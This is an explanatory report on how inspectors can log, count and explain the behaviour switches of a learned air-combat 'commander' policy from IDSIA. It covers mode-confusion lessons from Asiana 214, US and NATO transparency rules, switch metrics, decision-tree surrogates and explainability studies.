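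Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco in July 2013. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected a mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls speed. The crew did not realise this in time, and the aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed and hit the seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report named the unintended loss of automatic speed control as one of the causes, along with poor monitoring of the airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. The cockpit display showed the word HOLD, but the pilot flying still expected the automatic throttle to stop the aircraft from getting too slow.

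People lose track of changes they did not order, which is also a risk with the IDSIA commanders because they make every change without a person ordering it. Even a correct label helps only someone who knows what the system does under that label.

Most of the differences between the commander and an autopilot make the commander harder to supervise. Engineers wrote the rules by which an autopilot changes mode, so pilots can look them up and airlines can teach them. The commander learned its rules, so someone has to work them out before operators can be taught to anticipate its switches. An autopilot mode also has a specified function, whereas a control policy's behaviour comes from its training. And pilots usually supervise one aircraft, whose modes may stay the same for minutes. But the commander has only three behaviours, which makes it simpler in one respect than an airliner's automation,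 whose many modes can combine.

### What official rules require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies to American weapons that act partly or wholly on their own. It doesn't govern Swiss simulations, but a similar system would have to meet its requirements if the US military wanted to use it. In the directive, "commander" always means a human officer.

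The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A screen with the labels "attack", "engage" and "defend" would arguably provide that feedback, but none of the interface rules requires the screen to show why the system changed its behaviour.

Two other provisions are more demanding. One calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but the personnel who must be able to explain the technology could be engineers rather than the operator. The other requires the military services to review their training periodically, so that operators and officers understand how a system's autonomy works and its limits in realistic conditions, including the effects of enemy action. An operator who knows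 only the names of the behaviours would hardly meet that standard.

The directive also requires additional tests when what it calls an operating state is added or revised. A change to the "state transition matrix", which describes the system's ability to move from one state to another, may require new operational tests of the whole system. Suppose that attack, engage and defend count as operating states. In the IDSIA design any of them can already follow any other, so retraining the commander could change when an aircraft attacks without adding or removing a transition. The directive's general rule that changes need appropriate testing would still apply, but a matrix of possible transitions would not reveal this change, so testers would need to know the conditions for each switch.

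This text may soon be out of date. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the latest revision. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned that people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The distinction affects what an operator has to understand. Under the 2023 definitions, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects the targets, while the operator of a supervised autonomous weapon only needs to be able to step in and stop it.

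US targeting doctrine also foresees more supervision of this second kind. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an unpublished revision, approved in April, that anticipates a move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But someone who only monitors has to recognise a bad choice after the system has made it, and depends more on what the display shows.

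NATO's requirements are more general. Its 2021 AI strategy set out six principles of responsible use, which NATO kept when it revised the strategy in July 2024. Under the principle of explainability and traceability, applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Under governability, people should be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither NATO's principles nor the US directive specifies how much understanding is enough. Governability also depends on someone being able to tell an unintended switch from an intended one, which is hard without a standard for correct switches.

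### Who needs the answers

An operator watching the system live has only seconds and mainly needs to decide whether to intervene. A full explanation of one choice would arrive too late, especially if the commander has chosen again several times since. It is more useful to show the operator the current behaviour, some indication of how stable it is, and a warning when the commander picks something unusual for the situation. The warning requires someone to have established in advance what is usual.

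An after-action analyst can replay a battle, examine the commander's exact inputs and, with a suitable simulator, restart from a saved moment. This role is the closest to the stated purpose of the IDSIA group's May 2025 system, which is to find effective courses of action in simulated scenarios. But an analyst who knows in hindsight that an aircraft was about to be shot down, and can see all the aircraft on the map, may easily assume the commander had information it lacked.

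A certifier has to judge how the system will behave in battles that haven't taken place. Explaining a few well-chosen switches helps little, because the dangerous ones may be rare. *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (2023) argues that the black-box nature of neural networks makes decisions in safety-critical systems hard to verify and certify, and that explanations can help with both. The accuracy of explanations matters more to a certifier than to an analyst. If explanations are right for 95% of switches, an analyst can use one as a lead and check it against the replay, but a certifier needs to know what happens in the other 5%.

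### The questions for a check

1. **Which behaviour is active?** The label answers this as long as the record also identifies the aircraft and, where the commander can choose a target, the opponent.
2. **How often does the commander pick each behaviour, and for how long does it last?** Both figures are necessary. An aircraft that attacks half the time may do so in one long run or may alternate with engage at every decision point.
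3. **Under what conditions does it pick each one?** The answer should refer to the commander's actual inputs, such as distances and angles, and should hold in battles that the inspector did not use to find it.
4. **Why did it pick this behaviour now?** A general pattern may not cover the case at hand. If the commander usually defends when two opponents are close and has just attacked instead, the operator needs the reason for the exception.
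5. **What would have changed the choice?** For example, would the commander still have picked attack if the second opponent had been 2 km further away? The question is specific enough to test in a simulator.
6. **Does the behaviour match its name?** In the May 2025 version, an aircraft under the escape policy can still fire and shoot down opponents, although it earns no reward for this. The defend policy in three dimensions can also fire. An operator who sees "defend" and assumes that the aircraft will hold its fire could be wrong, even if every answer to the other five questions is correct.

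## Recording and counting the switches

An inspector can use a good record to find out which behaviour is active, how often the commander picks it and how long it lasts. The inspector also needs the record to answer the harder questions of under what conditions the commander picks a behaviour and why, so it should contain more than the counts require.

### The log entry

The log should have one entry for each time the system calls the commander for an aircraft. This invented example is for an F-16 in the three-dimensional version.

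| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Battle and settings | Battle 212, random seed 8841, three a side, opponents' mix 70/20/10 |
| Aircraft and network | F-16 no. 2, F-16 commander, version 3 |
| Time | Step 4,215 (42.15 s) |
| Commander's inputs | All the numbers the network received |
| Aircraft observed | Opponents 3 and 1, friendly A-4 no. 1 |
| Memory state | None in this version |
| Options available | Attack, engage, defend |
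| Probabilities | Attack 0.48, engage 0.41, defend 0.11 |
| Option picked, and how | Engage, sampled |
| Duration | 9 steps |
| Why it ended | Opponent 1 shot down A-4 no. 1 |
| Outcome | No kill or loss for this aircraft; team later won |

The log should record the exact numbers the network received, because its choice can be reproduced only from those. Selmonaj and colleagues scale every value to between −1 and 1, so the log should also include the original distances and angles for people to read. It should identify each observed aircraft as well, since the commander's inputs distinguish opponents only by how close they are.

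For the two-dimensional versions, the log must also include the commander's memory just before each call. An analyst could instead recompute it from the start of the battle, but one missing log entry would make every later result wrong.

The system should save the probabilities during the battle so that an analyst doesn't have to recompute them. Ray, the training library, "seems inconsistent" when it computes single actions, according to the instructions for the group's two-dimensional code, *Heterogeneous Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023). The group therefore stores the trained policies and computes their actions itself. Lockheed Martin's team had a similar problem with different graphics processors.

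The reason an option ended should name the aircraft involved, which may be a different one, like the A-4 in the example.

To capture the outcome, the log should record each part of the reward separately, not just the total. In the three-dimensional commander's reward, a perfect kill and the loss of the aircraft cancel out, so if two aircraft destroy each other the total can be zero, the same as if nothing had happened. The log should also include the next kill or loss and the result of the battle, because an option that lasts a fraction of a second will usually end before its consequences are clear.

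The counts depend on the settings. In the two-dimensional code, a user can change the size of each team, the number of opponents the commander observes and how often the opponents fight, which is 75% of the time by default. According to the instructions, an evaluation produces a file "with all metrics", but they do not list the metrics, so an inspector will probably need to add logging for individual decisions.

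Such a log would be small. The May 2025 commander receives 34 numbers per call. If a battle lasts 500 steps and each option lasts ten, three aircraft produce 150 entries per battle, or 150,000 over 1,000 battles. At four bytes per number, the inputs take up about 20 megabytes. A memory state of 200 numbers per entry would add 120 megabytes.

### Why the picked option is not enough

In the invented entry, the commander gave attack a higher probability than engage, but the system drew engage. Someone who saw only "engage" might wrongly assume the commander preferred it to attack and look for the reason. Selmonaj and colleagues do not specify whether the three-dimensional commander also sampled its options in the evaluation or always took the most probable one, so the log should record which method it used.

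The probabilities can also show that a switch is becoming more likely. Suppose the probability of attack falls from 0.95 to 0.7 and then to 0.5 over three decision points, and the system picks attack each time. A list of picked options would show no change, but a display that used the probabilities could warn the operator that the current behaviour had become less stable.

A list of options and times is still enough to count switches, but not to find the conditions behind them.

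### What to count

Several measures can come from the same log:

- **Activation frequency** is an option's share of all decision points.
- **Share of time** is the number of steps for which the option ran, divided by all steps.
- **Time per activation** is the number of steps for which the option ran, divided by the number of times the commander picked it.
- **Run length** is how long an aircraft stays in one behaviour before a switch, however many times the commander picks that behaviour again.
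- **Switch rate** is the number of switches divided by the number of decision points, leaving out each aircraft's first in a battle, which cannot be a switch.
- **A transition table** gives, for each pair of options, how often the commander went from one to the other.

Run length is closest to what an observer would call "an attack". In the three-dimensional version, a single activation lasts at most 15 steps, so if each step lasts 0.01 seconds, an aircraft that attacks for a minute goes through about 400 activations.

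Activation frequencies give little information about switching. Suppose that one aircraft has 40 decision points in a battle, and the commander picks attack 30 times, engage 8 times and defend twice. If the commander makes all the attack choices first, then the engage choices and then the defend choices, it switches only twice. If it returns to attack after every engage or defend choice, it can switch 20 times. The transition table below covers both battles, with the 2-switch battle first in each cell.

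| From | To attack | To engage | To defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 29 / 19 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 2 |
| Engage | 0 / 8 | 7 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Defend | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The main diagonal contains the repeated choices, and every other cell contains switches. The activation frequencies are 75%, 20% and 5% in both battles. In one, the aircraft attacks for a long time, then manoeuvres and finally flees. In the other, it repeatedly leaves attack for a single decision and then returns to it, which an operator would find much harder to follow.

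A switch rate is easier to interpret next to the rate that chance alone would produce. If the commander drew each option at random with fixed probabilities p, regardless of the situation, the expected switch rate would be:

$$1 - \left(p_{\text{attack}}^2 + p_{\text{engage}}^2 + p_{\text{defend}}^2\right)$$

For probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, this rate is about 0.40, or 15 switches in the 39 places where one is possible. A much lower rate means that the commander tends to keep the same behaviour, and a much higher rate means that it tends to alternate. A rate close to 0.40 doesn't prove that the choices are random, but it's a reason to check the probabilities before looking for a tactical explanation of each switch.

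An option's share of decisions can also differ from its share of time. Suppose the commander picks attack, engage and defend in 75%, 20% and 5% of decisions, and attacks last 5 steps on average while the other options average 15. Over 100 decisions, attack then accounts for 375 steps, engage for 300 and defend for 75, or 50%, 40% and 10% of the time.

The gap is probably small in the three-dimensional version, where only the loss of an aircraft can end an option early and a three-a-side battle has only six aircraft. In the May 2025 version, however, favourable firing positions also end options. That study's procedure checks for them at every step, so if a favourable position lasts for ten steps, the commander may choose ten times instead of once. These positions arise in close combat, where the commander is probably more likely to pick fight, so the share of fight decisions may overstate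 the time spent fighting.

Anyone who reports an average should explain how they weighted it. Suppose the commander picks attack at all 10 decision points of a short battle and at 30 of the 90 in a long one. Averaging the two battles' shares gives 67%, but attack makes up only 40% of all decisions. Uncertainty should be calculated from the number of battles, not the number of decisions, because choices made a fraction of a second apart are rarely independent.

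### Attack, engage and defend in three dimensions

Neither the three-dimensional study nor the May 2025 study reports switch rates, durations or transitions. The three-dimensional study does report activation frequencies, which Selmonaj and colleagues averaged over 1,000 battles and both types of aircraft. The table lists attack, engage and defend in that order.

| Aircraft a side | Commander with MA-SPO | Commander with MA-PPO |
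|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% / 20% / 4% | 56% / 40% / 4% |
| 5 | 77% / 18% / 5% | 59% / 36% / 5% |
| 10 | 72% / 21% / 7% | 61% / 33% / 6% |

According to the paper, the MA-SPO commander tends to become more cautious in larger battles, favouring engage and defend, while the MA-PPO commander becomes slightly more aggressive and picks attack more often. The MA-PPO figures support the claim about attack, whose share rises with each increase in battle size. But the share of defend also rises, from 4% to 6%, so this commander shifts from engage towards both attack and defend.

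The conclusion about MA-SPO is weaker. From three to five a side, attack rises by one point and engage falls by two, the opposite of the reported trend. Only the ten-a-side figures fit that trend, and there engage is just one point higher than at three a side. Only defend changes consistently, rising from 4% to 5% and then 7%. Its share grows under both algorithms, so the figures better support a simpler conclusion, that both commanders flee somewhat more often in larger battles.

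The shares change with battle size because an aircraft in a larger battle meets different situations, such as having a second opponent nearby more often. Each commander uses the same fixed network at every size, and its narrow view gives it no direct information about battle size, so it is also misleading to describe either commander as becoming cautious or aggressive.

The difference between the algorithms is larger than any of these changes. With three agents on each side, the MA-SPO commander chose attack 20 percentage points more often than the MA-PPO commander, but their win rates were almost the same. Each algorithm has only one reported set of results, so the difference in how often they chose attack could come from the algorithm or from ordinary variation between training runs.

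At ten a side, the MA-SPO commander picked its behaviours in almost the same proportions as its opponents' fixed mix of 70%, 20% and 10%, but it won far more often than it lost. Its advantage therefore probably comes from when it picks each behaviour and how long it keeps to it, rather than how often it picks each one.

If a commander chose at random at each decision point, with the same frequencies of 76%, 20% and 4%, it would switch at 38% of decision points. At six or seven decisions per second, that is about 2.5 switches per second for each aircraft. With the MA-PPO commander's frequencies of 56%, 40% and 4%, it would switch at 52% of decision points. The real switch rates could be far lower, and anyone who runs the public code could measure them.

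### Fight, escape and the choice of opponent

In May 2025, Selmonaj and colleagues tested 16 versions of the two-dimensional commander and reported how often each chose to fight. The versions differed in whether control was shared or central, whether the commander observed two or three opponents, whether it could choose a target, and whether it received an extra reward for choices the designers considered correct.

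The best version picked fight in 87.1% of decisions and won 63.7% of battles. A version that differed only in observing three opponents instead of two picked fight almost as often, at 84.9%, but won only 48.2%. Conversely, two of the shared versions had similar win rates, 47.4% and 48.9%, but picked fight in 91.2% and 69.3% of decisions, respectively.

Across all 16 versions, those that fought more tended to win more, with a correlation of 0.56. Most of that correlation comes from whether a version could choose its target. The eight versions with a choice of target picked fight in 82% to 94% of decisions and won 56% of their battles on average. The other eight picked fight in 68% to 79% of decisions and won 48% on average. Within the first group, the correlation between fighting and winning is about zero, and within the second it is 0.24. These groups are small, but the results give little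 reason to think that a commander would win more just by fighting more.

The list of options may affect the share of fight decisions. A commander that chose at random between fight and escape would fight half the time. If it could fight either of two opponents or escape, it would fight two-thirds of the time, and with three opponents, three-quarters. Trained commanders don't choose at random, but comparing fight shares between commanders with different option lists can still be misleading.

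The group compared target choices in four of these versions and found that commanders chose the nearest opponent most often overall. The shared commander that observed three opponents and received the extra reward often chose the second-nearest. The central commander that also observed three opponents, but trained without that reward, chose the third-nearest unusually often.

The preference for the nearest opponent may partly reflect the end of battles, when only one opponent is left to choose. A fairer count would use only decision points with at least two active opponents, so the log should list the available options. The count should also separate changes of target from switches between fight and escape, tracking each opponent by its fixed identity rather than its rank by distance.

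### Finding longer patterns

A transition table covers only one step at a time. To find longer patterns, an inspector can reduce each aircraft's log to its runs and count common series such as engage, attack, defend. Suppose that half of all switches away from engage lead to attack, and 40% of switches away from attack lead to defend. If only the current behaviour mattered, 20% of switches away from engage would lead to attack and then defend. If the actual share is 35%, what the aircraft did before attacking helps to predict what it does next. This may simply be because aircraft that attack after engaging are in different situations from those that attack after another behaviour.

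Kitware's *MIXTAPE*, a platform for training and examining teams of agents, is a ready-made tool for recording and displaying such data. Kitware developed it with Penn State University as part of a US Army research programme. It can replay two battles side by side, chart the parts of the reward over time, and draw a policy as a state machine, a diagram of critical decision points with arrows for the possible moves between them. Its core is open source, and it works with RLlib and Gymnasium, two libraries that the IDSIA group's two-dimensional code also uses, so it should be possible to connect MIXTAPE to that code.

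MIXTAPE also groups agents by the activity inside their neural networks, to find moments when they coordinate. This could mislead with the IDSIA commanders, because aircraft of the same type run identical networks in the three-dimensional version. Their activity may match because they observe similar situations, even when they are not coordinating. Kitware claims that the platform helps people understand why agents make specific choices, but its description includes no test results.

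A group at Singapore Management University has developed a method that extracts a short sequence of actions from many recorded battles. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) applies an early version to four tanks in the strategy game StarCraft II. The method reduced a winning battle of 254 steps to a table of 26 rows, each giving an action, such as "move north" or "attack enemy 2", and its time interval. An upper-level network guided the tanks from one point on the map to the next, but the table lists only moves and attacks, so a reader can't tell what the upper level chose.

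In a survey, overall agreement that the explanations were clear, useful and satisfactory was 86.67% for a simpler scenario and 83.33% for this one. Wai and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

The later version, which Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, describe in more detail, works as follows:

1. A memory network stores each distinct combination of the agents' actions, together with when it occurred.
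2. It then stores each battle as an ordered pattern of these combinations and merges similar battles. In one StarCraft scenario, 1,000 battles with 37,647 joint actions became 8,012 distinct combinations and 48 battle patterns.
3. The method divides the battle into short intervals and averages the actions in each.
4. It keeps only actions that at least two agents take in the same interval.
5. It merges identical neighbouring intervals into one entry with a count.

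The result for that scenario was a three-phase plan in which the four tanks spread out at a distance, advanced, and then fired together at one enemy after another. Wai and colleagues tested the plan by having the tanks follow it instead of their trained policy in ten runs of 1,000 battles each. The tanks won 93.2% of the time, compared with 93.7% under the trained policy. When the researchers removed the moves that spread the tanks out, the win rate fell to 19.8%.

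This is much stronger evidence than a survey, because it shows that the short sequence contains what the tanks needed to do to win. But a fixed sequence can succeed only if battles develop in much the same way each time, and Wai and colleagues rate the randomness of their StarCraft scenarios as low. They also extracted sequences from two tasks with more randomness, in which objects start in different places, but report no replay test for those. The IDSIA aircraft start each battle at random positions, so a list of options that described one battle perfectly would probably still fail if replayed at the same times in another. Wai and colleagues leave state information for future work, so their sequences show what the agents did and when, but not under what conditions.

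Thirty-one people also rated *MEASE*, giving median scores between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. For one question, participants judged whether the explanation contained accurate information, which they could do only by comparing it with a video. They were not asked to predict what the tanks would do next.

An inspector could apply the method to options instead of individual moves, but the rule that at least two agents must take the same action would omit any option that only one agent chooses. In a team of three, if one aircraft switches to defend while the other two attack, the summary would include only the attack, though the switch to defend may be what the operator most needs to know about. The inspector should therefore extract a separate sequence for each aircraft, or at least keep the actions that only one of them takes.

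## Finding the conditions under which each behaviour is chosen

Counting options can show that a commander chose attack in 76% of its decisions, but not the situations in which it did so. Selmonaj and colleagues did not examine those situations in the three-dimensional study, but they write that analysing conditions such as distance and aspect angle could identify them, and that they had done a similar analysis in earlier work. They also note that an analyst can read each aircraft type's strategy from the outputs of its own commander, so the F-16 and A-4 commanders need separate analyses.

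The group's earlier explainability study won the best-paper award at a NATO symposium on modelling and simulation, according to SUPSI. Selmonaj and colleagues review explanation methods for multi-agent reinforcement learning and adapt several of them to air-combat scenarios. They aim to connect the tactics that agents learn with reasons a person can understand, which they expect to help with planning and with training military personnel. The group presented the study in 2024, before the three-dimensional system appeared, so someone still has to find the conditions behind that system's choices. The general methods for doing so require only a good log and the ability to run the commander's network.

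### Maps of the chosen option

An option map shows which behaviour the commander favours at each combination of two inputs. To draw one, an inspector picks two inputs that probably matter, such as the distance to the nearest opponent and the antenna train angle (the angle between the aircraft's nose and that opponent). The inspector divides them into a grid with cells of, say, 1 km by 15°, and puts every logged decision in its cell. The inspector then averages the probabilities that the commander gave to attack, engage and defend in each cell, and colours the cell by the behaviour with the highest average. These averages are steadier than counts of picks if the commander samples its options, because sampling adds randomness to each pick. Cells whose decisions come from only a few battles should stay blank.

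A cell with mixed results is ambiguous. Suppose that at 3–4 km and 0–15° the averages are 60% attack, 25% engage and 15% defend. The commander may have no strong preference in these situations, or its choice may depend on something the map doesn't show. For example, if a second opponent is nearby in half of these decisions, the averages could be 30%, 42% and 28% with that opponent nearby, and 90%, 8% and 2% without it. The inspector should check how much the probabilities vary within each cell, and draw separate maps where they vary a lot.

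Maps from a log also can't separate the effects of inputs that tend to change together. For example, an aircraft close to an opponent has often just turned hard and lost speed, so a preference that seems to depend on distance may depend on speed instead. To separate the two, the inspector can start from one recorded observation, change only the inputs on the map, and run the network again for each cell.

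Some of the commander's inputs depend on one another, so the inspector has to change them together. Selmonaj and colleagues list 34 numbers that the May 2025 commander receives, including each opponent's position, distance and several angles. If the inspector moves an opponent without turning it, seven of those numbers change: two coordinates, the distance and four angles. Changing the distance alone would describe a situation that can't exist. The network would still output three probabilities, but they might be unrelated to how the commander behaves in battle. If one opponent moves past another, the two also swap places in the input. If the commander has a memory, the inspector must hold that fixed too, and the map then applies only to one history.

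*Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2024) uses reward decomposition to show another air-combat agent's preferences across tactical situations. A map of these preferences would show which kind of reward the agent expects in each region, whereas an option map shows only what the agent does there.

A map can show only two inputs at a time, which is a severe limit because 34 inputs make 561 pairs. Maps are best for checking a suspicion the inspector already has, and a decision tree is a good way to find one.

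### Fitting a decision tree to the commander

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A small surrogate for the three-dimensional commander might look like this invented one:

- Is the second-closest opponent within 4 km?
  - If yes, is the aircraft within 15° of that opponent's nose? Predict defend if it is, and engage if it isn't.
  - If no, is the nearest opponent within 20° of the aircraft's own nose? Predict attack if it is, and engage if it isn't.

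The fitting procedure tries every question of the form "is this input below this value?" and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each option. (This is the same formula as the switch rate of a commander that chooses at random.) Suppose 1,000 decisions include 750 attacks, 200 engages and 50 defends, an impurity of 0.395. Asking whether the second opponent is within 4 km might give these groups:

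| Group | Attack | Engage | Defend | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 km | 80 | 75 | 45 | 0.649 |
| Further away | 670 | 125 | 5 | 0.274 |

The groups' average impurity, weighted by size, falls to 0.349. The smaller group is more mixed than the original set, but it contains 45 of the 50 defend choices, so the next question can be chosen to separate those from the rest. The procedure repeats this within each group until it reaches a size limit. A tree with at most four questions in a row has up to 16 endings, which a person can read. A tree with ten can have 1,024, which makes it hardly easier to understand than the network.

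The inspector should train the tree to predict the commander's most probable option rather than the option it sampled. If three options have probabilities of 0.48, 0.41 and 0.11, even a perfect tree would predict the sampled option correctly only 48% of the time. The tree should use only information that the commander received, converted into kilometres and degrees. The inspector must test the tree on different battles from those used to fit it, because decisions a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. If they appear in both the fitting and test data, the tree can score well by memorising.

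The two-dimensional commanders have memory, so a tree that uses only the current observation can't reproduce a choice that depends on what happened ten seconds earlier, however large the tree is. Poor fidelity may therefore mean that the commander's choices depend on memory. The inspector can test this by adding information about recent events, such as the time since the last loss, to the tree's inputs.

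### Letting the tree play

The toughest test of a surrogate is to let it choose the options in new battles. A tree fitted only to the commander's own battles often does badly on this test. If it picks attack where the commander would have picked engage, the aircraft flies into a position that the commander would have avoided. The tree was fitted without examples from such positions, so its next choice is more likely to be wrong too.

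Ross, Gordon and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2011. If an imitator makes a mistake in a share ε of the expert's situations, its extra cost over T decisions can grow as εT² in the worst case. With a 1% error rate and 50 decisions, and counting each wrong choice as 1, the bound is 25, whereas mistakes that did not lead to further mistakes would add up to only 0.5. Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works like this for a commander:

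1. Record battles in which the commander chooses the options, and fit a tree to them.
2. Let the tree choose the options in new battles, with the same frozen control policies.
3. At each decision point in those battles, ask the commander's network what it would have picked.
4. Add these answers to the data and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat, and keep the tree that does best in separate test battles.

A commander with memory has to run throughout the battles that the tree controls, even though its choices have no effect there, because those choices depend on the observations it has received so far.

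VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, adds weights to this loop. Each decision's weight is the difference in value between its best and worst options. If attack, engage and defend are worth 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, the weight is 0.2, because the choice hardly matters. If they are worth 2, 1 and −3, the weight is 5, so training directs the tree's few splits towards situations like this. The IDSIA commanders don't provide a value for each option, because their critic estimates only one value for the whole situation. An inspector would have to estimate the option values by restarting from saved moments and imposing each option in turn.

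*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that trees extracted by VIPER also make it easier to formally verify a policy, meaning to prove mathematically that it has some property for every possible input. For example, someone might prove that a tree never picks attack while two opponents are behind the aircraft. But the proof would not guarantee that the commander behaves the same way unless the tree replaces it.

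DAgger is unnecessary if the goal is only to describe how the commander behaved in recorded battles. The tree's fidelity should then be measured on battles that the commander controlled, because battles controlled by the tree include situations the commander rarely encounters.

### Why high fidelity can mean nothing

The best commander of May 2025 picked fight in 87.1% of its decisions. A tree that asks no questions and always predicts fight therefore has a fidelity of 87.1%, without explaining when the commander chooses each behaviour. For the three-dimensional MA-SPO commander, a tree that always predicts attack would have a fidelity of about 76% at three a side, and one that never predicts defend could reach 96%.

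The problem is visible in the recall for each option, which is the share of the commander's choices of that option that the surrogate also predicts. The table compares the empty tree with a hypothetical useful one over 1,000 decisions, in which the commander chose fight 871 times and escape 129 times.

| Measure | Always fight | Useful tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fight decisions predicted correctly | 871 of 871 | 775 of 871 |
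| Escape decisions predicted correctly | 0 of 129 | 103 of 129 |
| Fidelity | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| Recall for fight | 100% | 89% |
| Recall for escape | 0% | 80% |
| Average of the two recalls | 50% | 84% |

These trees have almost the same fidelity, although only one of them contains any information about when the commander flees. That tree predicts escape 199 times but is right only 103 times, a precision of 52%, and recall doesn't reveal this weakness. If an operator relied on the tree to warn of an escape, about half of its warnings would be false, so a report should include the precision for each option as well as the recall.

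Giving the tree the previous option as an input can mislead an inspector in a similar way. If the commander switches at only 5% of decision points, the rule "same as last time" has a fidelity of 95% and good recall for every option, but it misses every switch. Including the previous option is sometimes justified, because a commander with memory may depend on it, but then the inspector has to score switches separately.

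A surrogate decision tree can be accurate on average but poor near the switching boundary, where a small change in the situation would change the commander's choice. Suppose 10% of decisions are near this boundary, with the commander's two highest probabilities within 0.2 of each other. If the tree agrees with the commander in 55% of these decisions and 97% of the others, its overall fidelity is still 92.8%. Some disagreement near the boundary is harmless, because the commander gives the top two options similar probabilities. It is more worrying if the tree misses switches at which the commander gave the new option a high probability, because the commander then responded strongly to something the tree leaves out. Those switches are the best ones to replay and examine.

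Good scores on all these measures don't prove that the tree uses the same inputs as the commander. If aircraft with a close opponent are usually slow, a tree that splits on speed and a commander that responds to distance can agree almost everywhere. The inspector can use a map to test the tree's conditions one at a time. To test a condition on speed, the inspector changes the speed in recorded observations, holds everything else constant, and checks whether the commander's probabilities change near the tree's threshold.

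### Comparing the conditions with the designers' own rule

For the May 2025 commander, the inspector can also compare the results with the rule the designers wrote into the reward. The inspector applies the rule's distances and angles to every logged decision and sorts the decisions into four groups, according to whether the rule favours fighting a particular opponent, favours escape, allows either, or favours neither.

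Suppose that of 1,000 decisions, the rule favours only fighting in 180, favours only escape in 60, allows either in 40, and doesn't cover the remaining 720. If the commander fights the right opponent in 171 of the 180 but escapes in only 21 of the 60, it agrees with the fighting half of the rule 95% of the time and with the escape half 35% of the time. A single agreement rate for those 240 decisions, 80%, would hide that difference. For the 720 decisions outside the rule, the tree is the only description available.

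The fitted tree's thresholds can also be compared with the designers' limits for a favourable opponent, which were 5 km and 15°. If the tree splits at 3 km instead, the commander has probably learned to wait until the opponent is closer. That would suit the aircraft type with the shorter cannon range but waste the other type's longer range. Because the same commander serves both types and can't tell them apart, a single threshold may be a compromise between them.

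A commander could learn the same conditions from its kills and losses alone, so agreement with the rule doesn't show that the rule caused the behaviour. The group trained an otherwise identical commander without the extra reward, so an inspector could fit a tree to each. Conditions that appear in both trees probably come from the combat itself. If a condition appears only with the extra reward, the rule is a likely cause, though the inspector would need several training runs of each version to exclude ordinary variation.

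Two features of the design complicate the count. The study evaluates the conditions for each opponent, but this commander observes only the two closest, so the rule may favour escape because of a third opponent that the commander can't observe. Favourable firing positions also trigger extra decisions, so the log overrepresents the situations to which the rule applies.

### Summaries as graphs and in words

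A tree describes one aircraft's choices. To describe what a team does over a whole battle, researchers often summarise the policy as a graph. In an abstract policy graph, each node is a simplified state, such as "both fires out, one victim left", and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one state to another. This suits a single agent or a central controller. With several independent agents, each has its own graph, and the reader has to work out how the graphs fit together.

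*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) presents a summary for agents that act separately, using a Hasse diagram, a graph that shows which tasks must come before which. The method goes through each agent's completed tasks in order and creates a node for each new task. If a task already has a node, the method adds the agent's name to it. It then draws an arrow to the task from the agent's previous one, and finally removes arrows that others make redundant. For example, if robot 1 does task A and then C, and robot 2 does B and then helps with C, arrows lead from A and B to C, which carries both robots' names. No arrow connects A and B, because neither robot's record shows which came first.

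With nine agents and seven tasks in a search-and-rescue simulation, the diagrams had eight nodes on average, compared with 534 for a set of policy graphs, one per agent. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage. Each diagram covers one episode, whereas the graphs cover 100, and all 100 diagrams in this scenario were different, although they had only six different arrow counts.

The method also answers questions in words. To answer "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?", a person chooses yes-or-no features that may be relevant, such as whether task A is complete. The program marks the points in many episodes where agents 2 and 4 completed C, and uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm to find the shortest logical formula that separates those points from the rest. It then turns the formula into a sentence, using "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for those whose order is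 unknown. For "why not" questions, the program looks for conditions that were missing, and for "what" questions, it lists the tasks that follow.

The answers are not always useful, because they can list many conditions that may or may not apply, and few people would learn anything from such a list. In a warehouse simulation with four agents and 19 tasks, the robots' timing varied so much that the answers to "when" questions contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

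Boggess and colleagues tested their summaries and answers in two user studies, with participants recruited from university mailing lists. In the study of summaries, 20 people answered six questions with the new summaries and six with the policy graphs, in varying order. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new summaries and 3.1 with the graphs, a statistically significant difference. But they rated the new summaries higher on only one of seven scales, completeness. The new summaries showed participants a table of who does which task and a list of ordering rules, produced from the Hasse diagrams, along with the three most frequent plans. The result therefore supports those tables and rules, but is only weak evidence on whether people can read the diagrams themselves.

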